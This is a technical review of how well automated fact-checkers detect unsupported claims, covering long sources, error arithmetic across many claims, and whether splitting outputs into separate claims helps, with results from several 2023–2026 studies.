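Schopf, Vladika and colleagues (2025) came first on the three-way version of the SciHal task (entailment, contradiction or unverifiable). In *Natural Language Inference Fine-tuning for Scientific Hallucination Detection*, they trained three small models on NLI data and then on SciHal's data. The models reached an F1 of 0.60 by majority vote, compared with 0.43 for GPT-4o with a plain prompt. On the version with all eight labels, their best model scored 0.50 and came second.

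These low scores are weak evidence of how checkers perform on ordinary scientific text, because the organizers had a language model alter three-quarters of the claims, and the test set contains only claims on which an expert and a language model had first disagreed. Schopf and colleagues also found very similar claims with different labels. When a claim included something absent from the reference, the annotators sometimes called it a contradiction and sometimes unverifiable, with almost the same justification. A model trained on such data can learn the annotators' habits, which a prompted model following the written definitions can't do.

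Bai, Si and colleagues (2026), in *InFi-Check*, measured accuracy on each kind of error separately. They inserted errors into otherwise accurate claims and asked models to name the type. The table shows how often two OpenAI models chose the right label without a worked example in the prompt.

| Inserted error | Claims | o3 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong relation, or a forecast presented as fact | 85 | 80% | 64% |
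| Wrong or oversimplified entity | 21 | 62% | 57% |
| Wrong time, place or other circumstance | 29 | 59% | 62% |
| Reversed cause or order of events | 30 | 0% | 17% |
| Added information | 38 | 82% | 61% |
| No error | 252 | 80% | 41% |

One type of error states a forecast as a fact, such as changing "The company forecast growth" to "The company grew". Another oversimplifies an entity, such as shortening "net revenue attributable to the parent company" to "net revenue". The table understates how often the models detected errors, because it doesn't count errors they detected but labeled incorrectly. Some rows also contain very few claims.

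Bai and colleagues' trained models averaged over 90% on this test, but they were trained on errors generated the same way as those in the test. On FRANK, an older set of labeled summaries, the models only had to give a yes-or-no verdict, and their better model scored 77.2% to GPT-5's 76.5%. Much of the trained models' apparent advantage on the first test probably came from familiarity with the error categories.

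In the 68 cases where Seo and colleagues upheld the human label, 47% of a strong model's mistakes came from overlooking a detail of the claim, 37% from misreading the evidence, 9% from overgeneralizing and 7% from errors with numbers. The reasons given in all 68 cases were convincing enough to pass a model's screening, so a plausible explanation is weak evidence of a correct verdict.

Checkers do much worse on numbers when they have to calculate. Rao and colleagues turned school math problems into 2,634 claims, half with the right answer and half with a plausible wrong one. MiniCheck-7B judged 51.3% of them correctly, barely better than guessing. Rao and colleagues' own small model scored 52.2%, which rose to 61.0% after training on extra scientific and arithmetic examples.

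A simple rule that compares the numbers in the claim and the source isn't a good substitute. In Hobbs and Hinson's system, such a rule caught 29 unsupported claims but wrongly rejected 107 supported ones. Negation and time cause errors mainly in some fields. They accounted for 33% of the errors Rao and colleagues' model made on SciFact, but under 1% of those on the math claims.

### Statements about chest X-rays

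Good results on general text may not carry over to a specialist field. In *Automated grounding verification of AI statements about chest radiographs*, Tayebi Arasteh, Joodaki and colleagues (2026) gave checkers a patient's X-ray report, one or two sentences from a medical reference site and a statement such as "pleural effusion is present" (fluid around the lungs). The statement counted as supported only if the report agreed with it and the cited sentences backed it up. They set each checker's cut-off so that it accepted 90% of the supported examples in their main test set.

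In 1,444 cases, an AI-written statement agreed with the report but the citation did not support it. Five general models accepted 83% of these statements on average. Six public checkers, including two MiniCheck models and AlignScore, accepted between 60% and nearly 100%.

The public checkers failed partly because they were designed for a different task. They look for support anywhere in one document, and here that document combined the report and the citation. The general models' prompt stated both requirements, so their failure is harder to explain this way. But they had to answer with a single word, and reasoning or worked examples might have helped.

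Training fixed much of the problem. Models trained on examples where either the report or the citation failed to support the statement accepted 17% of the 1,444 on average. Training cut Qwen3-8B's rate from 88% to 12%.

But the trained checkers raised more false alarms than the general models on unfamiliar reference text. They accepted 18% to 73% of statements that agreed with the report and cited supporting sentences from articles outside the training data, while the general models accepted 79% to 95%. Some of those rejections may have been right, because two radiologists both confirmed only 2 of the 12 supporting sentences that the researchers had selected from these articles. The radiologists agreed almost perfectly about what a patient's report said (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less about whether a reference sentence supported a finding (0.57).

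The study also shows that a good overall score can mislead. A simple word-frequency model that never saw the patient's report had an AUROC of 0.966, higher than any general model or public checker, but it could not distinguish between two patients with opposite reports and the same citation.

A strong model can also reach the right verdict without using the source. In a small test from *How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 55 of 63 general claims correctly with the right evidence and 51 with no evidence. On 55 climate claims, it got 39 right with evidence and 38 without. High accuracy on such claims therefore does little to show that a checker can tell whether a particular source supports them.

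### Comparing models with an imperfect checker

Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five leading checkers on 11 datasets and found that they disagreed with one another and often misjudged a system's overall accuracy. The checkers were also biased against outputs that paraphrased heavily or drew on distant parts of the source. Godbole and Jia advise users to validate a checker by hand on their own kind of text first.

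Hobbs and Hinson's figures show how large such a bias could be. Their system accepts 95% of supported claims in the CNN news summaries but only 65% in AggreFact-XSum, whose one-sentence summaries paraphrase heavily. It catches 58% of unsupported claims in the CNN summaries and 85% in AggreFact-XSum. Suppose 95% of the claims from each of two models are supported, but one model writes like the CNN summaries and the other like AggreFact-XSum. The checker would report 92% support for the first model and 62% for the second. This is only an illustration, because the datasets differ in more than paraphrasing, but the gap is far larger than most real differences between models.

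Better labels and training data address part of Godbole and Jia's criticism. MiniCheck's score rose almost 8 points when Seo and colleagues cleaned the test set, although how they selected examples may have inflated the gain. ClearCheck improved on exactly the claims its new training data targeted. But the bias against paraphrase seems to persist. Hobbs and Hinson's system accepts 71% of supported claims from Wikipedia, and they trace many of its errors to strictness, such as rejecting a fair paraphrase. This explanation is tentative because they relied on AI agents to read the errors.

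Published scores for the same checker can also conflict. On SciFact, MiniCheck-7B has a macro F1 of 89.8 in Seo and colleagues' study but a balanced accuracy of 50.0% in Rao and colleagues' study. The two studies used different samples and measures, but these differences are unlikely to explain such a large gap. A checker that gives every claim the same verdict has a balanced accuracy of exactly 50%, so the low score may reflect a problem with how Rao and colleagues ran the model.

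Measuring a checker's accuracy by hand takes more labeled claims than the total may suggest, because the number of claims with the rarer label limits how precise the estimate can be. Only 57 of the CNN dataset's 558 claims are unsupported, and the 95% interval for Hobbs and Hinson's balanced accuracy on it runs from 69.8% to 83.0%.

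## Why does accuracy fall with longer sources and longer outputs?

A longer source makes each verdict less reliable, because the passages needed to check a claim may be far apart and the checker may never read them together. A longer output contains more claims, so the checker is more likely to get at least one wrong even if each verdict is as reliable as before.

### Evidence that the checker never reads

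In 2022 most language models dropped the end of a source that was too long by default, typically after 512 tokens, according to Schuster and colleagues. They tested their own NLI model on short claims paired with whole documents, mostly news. It did well on documents much longer than its training examples, but its performance fell sharply around the input limit. On documents of more than 512 tokens, its F1 was only 0.21. Scoring the claim against each sentence of the document separately and using the highest score raised this to 0.41.

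A higher input limit helps with documents that fit under it. *Fast and Faithful* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a checker limited to about 8,000 tokens with one that reads 32,000. The test used 337 answers based on stories, articles and government reports averaging about 17,500 tokens. A language model had inserted false statements into about half of the answers. The 8,000-token checker had to drop text in 95% of cases and caught 6% of the false statements, while the 32,000-token checker caught 55%.

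Liu, He and colleagues attribute the gap to evidence missing from the smaller checker's truncated input. This is probably not the whole explanation. A checker should reject a claim if it finds no evidence for it, so missing text should cause false alarms rather than missed errors. The smaller checker may have learned to reject claims only when it detected a contradiction. Truncation may also have removed part of the answer, which comes last in the input.

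The larger checker wasn't strong either. Its recall of 0.55 and F1 of 0.50 imply that more than half of its alarms were false. In a separate test, the underlying model could reliably connect words up to about 2,000 tokens apart but performed poorly beyond 4,000. An input limit of 32,000 tokens therefore doesn't guarantee that a checker can combine a fact on the first page with one on the last.

### Cutting the source into chunks

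Suppose a council report gives the library's repair budget on page 3 and the final bill on page 90. If a checker reads the report in chunks, no single chunk will support the claim that the repairs went over budget. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) therefore treats the verdicts on chunks as provisional and considers the evidence as a whole at a later stage.

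Splitting the source into longer chunks reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. In *Fast and Accurate Factual Inconsistency Detection Over Long Documents*, Lattimer, Chen and colleagues (2023) argued for large chunks over the single sentences SummaC uses, because checking one sentence at a time misses support spread across a passage. Their checker, SCALE, prompts a Flan-T5 model to judge whether each chunk implies a given sentence of the output. It uses the probability of "Yes" as the chunk's score and keeps the highest score from any chunk.

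ScreenEval, a dataset built to test SCALE, contains 52 television scripts averaging 6,073 tokens, with summaries by people, GPT-4 and an older model. SCALE reached an AUROC of 76.1%, while SummaC scored 50.9% and Schuster and colleagues' method 42.2%, no better than guessing. SCALE's results improved steeply as its chunks grew to about 1,000 tokens.

Scripts probably favor large chunks more than most texts do, since a line like "I told him last night" means little without the lines before it. The comparison is also rough, because the dataset's statistics list only 58 inconsistent sentences. Larger chunks stopped helping sooner on short claims about Wikipedia articles. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) tested chunks of 1 to 20 sentences and found weak results below 5 sentences and a plateau above 13.

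Longer sources also give the checker more chances to find false support. Most of these checkers accept a claim if any one chunk seems to support it. Suppose a checker has a 1% chance of wrongly marking each chunk as support for a false claim, and these errors are independent. It would accept the claim about 10% of the time with 10 chunks and 63% of the time with 100. Real errors aren't independent, but longer sources do tend to contain more passages that nearly match a false claim.

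*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes a checker that reads the source whole, then in halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths, which takes at most 31 readings per claim. It subtracts the strongest sign of contradiction from the strongest sign of support. Because the number of readings is capped, the chunks grow with the source. The paper's main test used news articles of 700 to 800 words, where the smallest chunks are two or three sentences long. In a 16,000-word report, they would be 1,000 words long.

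### A stress test on stories, judgments and papers

In *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) ran the broadest test of older checkers on long sources. They used science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and sets of computer science papers, with average lengths from about 6,000 to 15,000 tokens. For each summary sentence, they retrieved the most similar source sentences and added some of the neighboring text to each. The checker scored the summary sentence against each of these snippets. They kept the highest score for each sentence and averaged these scores over the summary.

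The team then had GPT-4o edit the summaries in seven ways meant to preserve their accuracy. It paraphrased, simplified, or shortened them, swapped in synonyms, reduced the range of vocabulary, added an unrelated sentence from the source, or introduced logically equivalent negations ("not inexpensive" for "expensive"). A reliable checker should give nearly the same score before and after. The table shows average scores on the court judgments for five of the edits.

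| Checker | Original | Paraphrased | Shortened | Simplified | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC, zero-shot | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC, convolutional | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
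| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval (a model trained to answer yes-or-no questions about a text's quality) were fairly stable except on the negated summaries. AlignScore's score fell by more than a quarter when GPT-4o merely reworded a summary. Most checkers' scores shifted less on the stories and the scientific papers.

Mujahid and colleagues conclude that checkers commonly fail on logically equivalent negation, but their evidence is weak. When they compared the edited summaries with the originals, an NLI model marked 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated versions as contradictions, compared with at most 5.2% for the other edits. They argue that a sentence can look contradictory in isolation while the summary as a whole keeps its meaning. However, in the example they print, the edit changes a statement that certain neural networks learn from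 observations into a statement that they do not. A checker should give that sentence a lower score, so some of the fall in the last column is probably correct.

Including more text around each retrieved sentence also raised scores. On the judgments, AlignScore rose from 0.36 with the sentence alone to 0.52 with one neighbor on each side and 0.64 with two. MiniCheck rose from 0.47 to 0.60. The two versions of SummaC barely improved, from 0.36 to 0.39 and from 0.33 to 0.34, probably because SummaC still compares one sentence at a time.

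These results don't show that the higher scores are more accurate, because the study has no human labels for which summary sentences the sources support, and a wider snippet can raise the scores of false sentences as well as true ones. Stability under editing doesn't show accuracy either, since a checker that gave every text a score of 1 would pass all seven tests. The very low scores are more informative. People wrote the story summaries, and AlignScore gave them an average of 0.10 when it compared them with one source sentence at a time. Human summaries contain some unsupported material, but an average that low suggests many false alarms.

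The study also looked at claims that resemble many parts of the source, by measuring each summary sentence's average similarity to every sentence in the document. For example, one legal summary says that an applicant lacked procedural safeguards, a broad claim that rests on many paragraphs. It also says that two civilian members of a board were absent, which a single passage could confirm. Scores fell as average similarity rose, more strongly on the judgments than on the stories. AlignScore and BARTScore fell most.

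This is probably because the evidence for a broad claim is scattered, so no single snippet contains enough of it. The pattern reversed for many checkers on the scientific papers. Those sources consist of several papers on one topic, and Mujahid and colleagues suggest that a claim there may resemble many sentences because several papers repeat it. The broad claims in the legal summaries may also have been less accurate, but there were no human labels to check this.

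### What longer context windows have changed

Most documents no longer need to be truncated. In 2023 Lattimer and colleagues had to shorten the television scripts for ChatGPT, which accepted only 4,096 tokens. ChatGPT had a macro F1 of 56.5, compared with 78.0 for GPT-4 and 73.9 for a larger SCALE model whose cut-off was tuned on the test. OpenAI's documentation lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens for *GPT-6 Astra*, enough for about 150 of those scripts. Page 3 and page 90 of the council report can therefore both fit in a current prompted judge's input.

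A model that can take in a long prompt may still use it poorly. Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026), in *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, placed the evidence for a claim at 11 different points in a prompt and filled the rest with text from the Wikipedia article on llamas. They tested five open-weight models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on prompts of about 2,000 to 16,000 tokens. Accuracy generally fell as the prompt grew, and it was lower with the evidence in the middle than at either end.

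Putting the evidence in a long prompt can greatly reduce accuracy. On one set of Wikipedia claims, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model was right 82% of the time when it saw only the claim and the evidence. When the evidence was 70% of the way through a prompt of about 8,000 tokens, it was right 64% of the time. It scored 62% without any evidence, so the evidence in the long prompt barely helped. The accuracy of a newer model, Qwen3 with 32 billion parameters, varied much less. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) likewise found that longer inputs can lower performance even when a model has located the right information.

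Both studies used older or smaller models, so these results don't show how much accuracy the leading models of late 2026 lose. But an article about llamas is easy to ignore, and a long financial report with similar figures for different years and subsidiaries should be a harder test.

### A hundred verdicts at once

Longer outputs can lower accuracy when the checker treats the whole output as one claim. Schuster and colleagues found that their model's F1 dropped as the text being checked grew longer, probably because a longer text makes several statements and only some of them may be true. Checking each claim separately avoids this problem but produces many verdicts, each of which can be wrong.

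If a checker rejects 5% of correct claims and its mistakes are independent, a report of 100 correct claims has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, chance of passing every check. A user who accepts only reports with no rejected claims would therefore reject nearly every fully correct report of this length.

The familywise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive among many tests. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) uses the term for a similar problem with thousands of tests. For the flawless report, this rate is 99.4%. To lower it to 5%, the checker would have to wrongly reject only about 1 in 2,000 correct claims. Hobbs and Hinson's system wrongly rejects 15% of correct claims in RAGTruth.

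Now suppose that 5 of the 100 claims are wrong and that the checker catches 90% of wrong claims. On average it flags 4.5 of the 5 wrong claims and 4.75 of the 95 correct ones. About half of its flags are false alarms, but the checker can still be useful because a person who reads the nine or ten flagged claims instead of all 100 will find most of the errors. The chance that the checker catches all five is 0.9⁵, or 59%.

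The table applies the same error rates to reports of different lengths.

| Claims in the report | 20 | 100 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a flawless report passes every check | 36% | 0.6% | Less than 1 in 100 billion |
| Wrong claims, if 5% are wrong | 1 | 5 | 25 |
| Average number of wrong claims missed | 0.1 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Average number of false alarms | 0.95 | 4.75 | 23.75 |
| Chance of catching every wrong claim | 90% | 59% | 7% |

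The checker is equally accurate on each claim in all three columns. As the report grows, the checker remains almost as useful to a reader who only needs most of the claims to be right, but it gives almost no assurance that every claim is right.

Averaging the verdicts makes a single error even harder to detect in a long report. With 100 claims, one false claim can lower the mean by at most 0.01. Chance variation in the number of false alarms typically moves the mean by about 0.02, so a reader can't tell from the mean whether the report contains one serious error.

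By contrast, the checker from Oukelmoun and colleagues flags the entire response if the evidence against any one claim is at least as strong as the evidence for it. This rule suits short summaries better than long reports. The checker also limits the list of extracted claims to 512 tokens, so it would never examine the later claims in a long report.

### When mistakes come in groups

The arithmetic above assumes that mistakes on different claims are independent, which is rarely true within a single report. *EAVer* (2026) points out that claims in a long text often depend on overlapping evidence, so misreading one page can lead to several wrong verdicts. It also found that language models not specially trained as checkers are strongly biased toward "supported". The verdicts also share a cut-off, so one that is too strict for a report's style will produce false alarms throughout.

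Correlation changes how often mistakes occur together, but the checker still flags an average of 4.5 wrong claims and 4.75 correct ones per report. Suppose the 100 claims of a flawless report fall into 20 groups of five, and the checker gives every claim in a group the same verdict. The chance that it flags nothing rises from 0.6% to 0.95²⁰, or 36%.

The same clustering makes the checker more likely to miss every wrong claim in a report. If it has a 10% chance of missing each of five wrong claims and its mistakes are independent, it misses all five in one report in 100,000. If the mistakes all come from misreading the same page, it misses all five in one report in 10. Running the same checker again on that page would probably repeat the mistake, so a second check is more useful with a different checker or different evidence.

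One way to avoid assuming independence is to set the cut-off using whole responses instead of single claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, did this for answers a model wrote after searching Wikipedia. They deleted any claim that scored below the cut-off, with the aim that every remaining claim in an answer would be supported. To set the cut-off, they recorded the highest score of any unsupported claim in each of 30 answers. For a target of 95%, the cut-off was the largest of these 30 scores. They then tested it on 30 other answers and repeated the procedure with 100 different splits.

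Meeting the requirement meant removing most of the claims. Across two models and three sets of questions, only 11% to 43% of the claims remained after filtering, and 17% to 60% of the answers had any content left. The hardest case was GPT-6 Luna on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. Before filtering, 65% of its answers were fully supported. After filtering, 83% of its answers were empty, and 89% of the rest were fully supported. The empty answers count as successes toward the 95% target because they contain no unsupported claims.

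Ranking claims with a better score would probably preserve more of them. Rehman and Yeh ranked claims by their similarity to the retrieved passages rather than by entailment, so a claim can rank high even when a passage contradicts it. For example, "the library reopened on Friday" is very similar to a passage that says it reopened on Monday. The labels are also uncertain, because in each test the same model wrote the answers and judged whether the evidence supported them.

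## Does splitting an output into separate claims help?

Most checking pipelines have a language model list a report's claims. This step is called claim decomposition, and experiments on it have had mixed results. It tends to help weaker checkers on passages that make several statements, but it often hurts stronger checkers on single sentences because splitting introduces errors.

### What each method extracts and discards

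*FActScore* (2023) counts "atomic facts", short facts that each contain a single piece of information. *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version, lists the assumptions behind the percentage of supported facts: nobody could dispute whether the source supports a fact, all facts matter equally, and the source never contradicts itself. FActScore's splitter keeps everything, including opinions and hypotheticals, and leaves pronouns as they are. For example, *VERISCORE* (2024) reports that it extracted "His notable film credits include The Game" from a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty.

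SAFE, a 2024 method, reuses FActScore's splitting prompt, then rewrites vague references such as "his" and drops claims that seem irrelevant to the user's question. When Song, Kim and Iyyer ran SAFE on five texts, it dropped about 23 of 211 claims, and more than half of the dropped claims were relevant.

VeriScore extracts only claims that someone could verify, ignoring advice, fiction and personal opinion. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with whatever times, places and other details are needed to identify it. The extraction model receives each sentence with up to three sentences before it and one after, so it can replace pronouns as it extracts. VeriScore found 0.03 claims per sentence in GPT-4's short stories and 2.31 in GPT-4's continuations of nonfiction books. Annotators preferred VeriScore's lists to SAFE's in 334 of 360 judgments, but they had been instructed to favor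 lists with little uncheckable content, which is what VeriScore aims to produce.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) describes Claimify, which extracts claims in three stages. The first removes unverifiable sentences or parts of sentences. The second checks for ambiguity and, if the context doesn't resolve it, discards the whole sentence, including any parts that are clear. For example, a sentence might say that AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B, without making clear whether each company did both. The third stage writes the claims and puts inferred context in brackets, as in "John [a celebrity] has called for peace [in the Middle East]".

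Metropolitansky and Larson compared the methods on 396 long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. "Details" in the table are the separate pieces of information in a sentence.

| | SAFE | VeriScore | Claimify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extracted | 24,185 | 7,475 | 12,533 |
| Sentences that yielded a claim | 98.7% | 40.4% | 58.3% |
| Claims that follow from the answer | 96.6% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Checkable details covered | 87.4% | 56.1% | 87.6% |
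| Uncheckable details left out | 26.2% | 96.9% | 88.8% |

VeriScore's claims missed 44% of the checkable details, so an answer could pass every check with nearly half of those details unexamined. SAFE, by contrast, sends most of the uncheckable material to the checker, which will tend to mark it as unsupported.

The comparison probably makes Claimify look better than it is. The coverage figures exclude the sentences that Claimify discarded as ambiguous, and GPT-4o both extracted the claims and graded them. However, Metropolitansky and Larson reviewed 806 of the coverage labels by hand and agreed with 97% of them.

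### A good split and a bad one

An example is the sentence "In 1882 the German physician and microbiologist Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis." It is adapted from *Decomposition Dilemmas* by Hu, Long and Wang (2024), which is also the source of the bad split below.

| Bad split | Better split |
|---|---|
| The bacterium causes tuberculosis. | Robert Koch discovered the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. |
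| The bacterium was discovered by Robert Koch. | Koch's discovery of the tuberculosis bacterium dates from 1882. |
| The bacterium was discovered in 1882. | Robert Koch was a German physician and microbiologist. |
| Robert Koch was a German physician. | |
| Robert Koch was a microbiologist. | |

Three of the five claims in the bad split don't identify the bacterium. This does little harm if the source is an article about Koch and tuberculosis. But a checker that has to search for evidence may find a page about another bacterium and accept or reject the claim for the wrong reason.

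The number of claims also changes the score. If the original sentence had wrongly given the year as 1892, a perfect checker would support four of the five claims in the bad split (80%), but only two of the three in the better one (67%). Trivial claims inflate the percentage in the same way. SAFE split a single remark about Longwood House into four overlapping claims, the first of which was that it is a place.

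Splitting has no natural stopping point. Metropolitansky and Larson show that splitting a claim about a plastic bag ban in California and New York could eventually yield "California exists". They therefore leave atomicity out of their criteria for a good claim.

A splitter can also change what the text says. In another of Hu and colleagues' examples, the text falsely states that Ferdinand Marcos and José Rizal founded the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. The splitter turned this into four claims that they did not found these institutions. A checker with good evidence would pass all four and miss the error in the original text. Splitting can also lose the connection between two claims, such as a causal link, even when each claim is accurate by itself.

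### Restoring the missing context

Decontextualization means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. Deciding how much context to restore is difficult because a claim can look complete while missing context that affects the verdict. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast episode about electric cars in which John Smith argues for government regulations. If the extracted claim is "John Smith supports government regulations", a checker might find that he opposes regulating AI and reject the claim, even though this doesn't contradict the original sentence.

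They therefore propose judging context by its effect on the verdict. They write a second version of each claim with as much context as possible, search for evidence separately for each version, and compare the results. With Google searches, the two versions received different verdicts for 11.5% of Claimify's claims, 11.9% of VeriScore's and 12.5% of SAFE's. For another 7.9% of Claimify's claims, both versions passed, but the evidence for the shorter one did not support the fuller one. Some of these differences may come from chance variation in the search results, but many verdicts still depended on context that the methods had failed to restore.

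Context can be missing from the source as well. Metropolitansky and Larson first tried using an NLI model to confirm that the extracted claims followed from the original answers. One answer contained the sentence "However, it was not implemented until 1998", and the claim was that the programming language Plankalkül was not implemented until 1998. The model labeled the pair neutral because it hadn't received the previous sentence, which identified the language. Rewriting the claims can't prevent this mistake, and any checker that reads one source sentence at a time can make it.

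Giving the NLI model the question and the surrounding text helped, but the input often exceeded the model's 512-token limit. Metropolitansky and Larson labeled 80 claims by hand. The model's labels differed from theirs on 32 claims when its input was only the sentence, and on 12 when the input included the context. GPT-4o's labels, produced with a written prompt, differed on 5.

Restoring missing context in claims may not help when the source is already given. *MiniCheck* reports an experiment in which GPT-4 rewrote claims from seven datasets to add this context, changing between 11% and 57% of them. None of the eight checkers tested improved, and the largest loss was 1.4 points. The paper suggests that a checker can often guess what a pronoun means because the claim and its source share a topic. It adds that restoring context should still matter when a claim is also used as a search query.

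### Results that conflict

Three studies from 2023 and 2024 reached different conclusions about splitting. WiCE, a study of claims from Wikipedia, found that splitting improved an NLI model's verdicts. FELM, which tested checkers on ChatGPT's answers, found that splitting helped ChatGPT as a checker but hurt GPT-4. Hu and colleagues cite both and set out to explain the conflicting results.

The third study, the *MiniCheck* paper, split each claim into its facts, usually two to four, and accepted the claim only if the checker accepted every fact. Five of the eight checkers improved by 0.1 to 1.2 points, and three got worse by 1.4 to 3.3 points. GPT-4 gained 0.3 points but cost nearly twice as much to run. The paper concludes that splitting isn't worthwhile without a clear gain in accuracy.

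Hu and colleagues tested the splitting prompts from FActScore, VeriScore and WiCE with several checkers. They searched for evidence separately for each claim and based the verdict on the harmonic mean of the claim scores. The table shows balanced accuracy.

| Texts | Checker | Unsplit | VeriScore's prompt | WiCE's prompt | FActScore's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia claims from WiCE | AlignScore | 54.8 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 56.9 |
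| Wikipedia claims from WiCE | MiniCheck-7B | 80.0 | 74.7 | 76.8 | 71.1 |
| ChatGPT answers from FELM | MiniCheck-7B | 56.8 | 59.0 | 58.8 | 56.3 |
| ChatGPT answers from FELM | GPT-4o-mini | 65.3 | 67.3 | 64.4 | 57.9 |

Splitting caused larger losses than gains. MiniCheck lost almost 9 points on Wikipedia claims when FActScore's prompt split each one into about four pieces, and GPT-4o-mini lost more than 7 points on the ChatGPT answers. The gains were around 2 points, which on the set of 184 ChatGPT answers is a difference of about four answers.

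Hu and colleagues also report that splitting raised MiniCheck's F1 on the ChatGPT answers from 48 to about 68. Most of this gain came from the checker passing answers more readily. With FActScore's prompt, MiniCheck passed 81% of the supported answers instead of 38%, but the published figures imply that it also passed 68% of the unsupported ones, up from 25%. Its balanced accuracy fell slightly.

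### Simpler checks against added errors

Hu and colleagues explain the mixed results as a trade. Separate claims are easier to judge than a whole passage, but writing them and searching for evidence several times creates new chances for error. They express the net gain as

gain = A(parts) × (1 − E) − A(whole) × (1 − e).

A is the checker's accuracy, either on the simpler parts or on the whole text. E is the combined chance of an error from splitting the text and from the repeated searches, and e is the chance that a single search for the whole text goes wrong.

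As a made-up example, suppose E is 10% and e is 2%. A weak checker that is right on 60% of whole texts and 75% of the parts gains about 9 points from splitting (0.75 × 0.90 = 0.675, compared with 0.60 × 0.98 = 0.588). A strong checker that is right on 85% of whole texts and 90% of the parts loses about 2 points (0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81, compared with 0.85 × 0.98 = 0.833). Hu and colleagues did not measure E or e, so the formula is a plausible explanation of their results but doesn't predict how a particular system will do.

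Their best evidence comes from an experiment that varied both the length of the text and the number of claims. They combined sentences from Copilot answers into 3,000 texts of one to nine sentences and had GPT-4o divide each text into a fixed number of claims. For one-sentence texts, F1 fell steadily from 0.94 without splitting to 0.85 with nine claims. For five-sentence texts, it rose from 0.75 to 0.86 with three or four claims, then fell to 0.79 with nine. At every length, the best number of claims was no higher than the number of sentences. FActScore's prompt splits text much more finely, producing an average of 58 claims from each full Copilot answer.

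In another, weaker test, they lengthened the Wikipedia claims by adding the preceding sentences. Splitting then helped MiniCheck slightly instead of hurting it, but the largest gain was 1 point on a score near 55%. They also kept the original labels, although an added sentence might itself be unsupported, so some labels were probably wrong.

Part of the accuracy lost to splitting comes from poor splits, and better splits can recover it. Hu and colleagues had the splitting model check its list of claims for omissions, ambiguity, excess fragments and changes of meaning, then rewrite it. On the ChatGPT answers, this raised GPT-4o-mini's balanced accuracy with FActScore's prompt from 57.9% to 67.0%, slightly above the 65.3% it reached without splitting.

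### A test on peer reviews

*PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed recent evidence. It examines reviewers' comments on scientific papers, because factual errors in these comments are common enough to matter and hard to catch. A reviewer may misread the paper or complain that it lacks an experiment it contains. Many comments only imply their claims. For example, "Did the authors test other models?" presupposes that the paper doesn't report such a test.

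The ReviewFact benchmark has 9,267 comments on 217 papers, with labels based on experts' judgments. Of these comments, 6,466 are on natural language processing (NLP) papers, 2,585 on natural-science papers and 216 on machine learning papers. Of the comments on NLP papers, 4.8% contain a factual error.

In the PremiseCheck method, GPT-5.5 rewrites a comment as one to six explicit statements, called premises, without seeing the paper. The decision model Jev then judges whether each premise is about the paper or about general knowledge, and estimates the probability that it is true. The lowest probability becomes the comment's score. The table shows the checkers' AUROC on the NLP reviews when they judge each comment whole and when they judge GPT-5.5's premises. Guessing would give 50.

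| Checker | Whole comment | Premises |
|---|---|---|
| Jev | 49.9 | 63.0 |
| Microsoft Decision-1 | 53.6 | 64.3 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 53.7 | 62.4 |
| Kev-27B | 54.3 | 63.0 |
| Perplexity Decider | 57.2 | 62.6 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 59.5 | 54.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 63.2 | 62.7 |

Splitting raised Jev from chance to the level of GPT-5.5, and the other decision models and GPT-5.4-mini gained 5 to 11 points. GPT-5.5 gained nothing. This fits Hu and colleagues' account, but some of the decision models' gains came from GPT-5.5 working out what a comment implies. Weaker splitters gave mixed results. With Kev-27B as the checker, the AUROC was 65.4 when Nemotron Super 3 wrote the premises and 57.5 when Gemma 3 27B did.

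The MiniCheck-7B results show that whether splitting helps depends on more than the checker's strength. MiniCheck was better than Jev on whole comments but much worse on premises, because it rejects too many correct ones. Excluding premises that say the paper omits something, MiniCheck gave 25.5% a probability below 0.3, compared with 11.2% for Jev. Under the minimum rule, one low score marks the whole comment as suspicious. At these rates, if each comment has three premises and the checker's mistakes are independent, 59% of comments would get at least one low score from MiniCheck, compared with 30% from Jev.

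The minimum score did better than the mean in Song, Yan and colleagues' test, with an AUROC of 61.8 against 59.4. They ran this comparison on the 216 machine learning comments with an earlier version of the splitting prompt, so the difference is weak evidence. The mean was slightly better, 54.7 to 53.3, when the labels also counted errors of judgment, such as complaints about unimportant matters. One possible reason is that a single false premise makes a comment factually wrong, while an unreasonable complaint may contain none.

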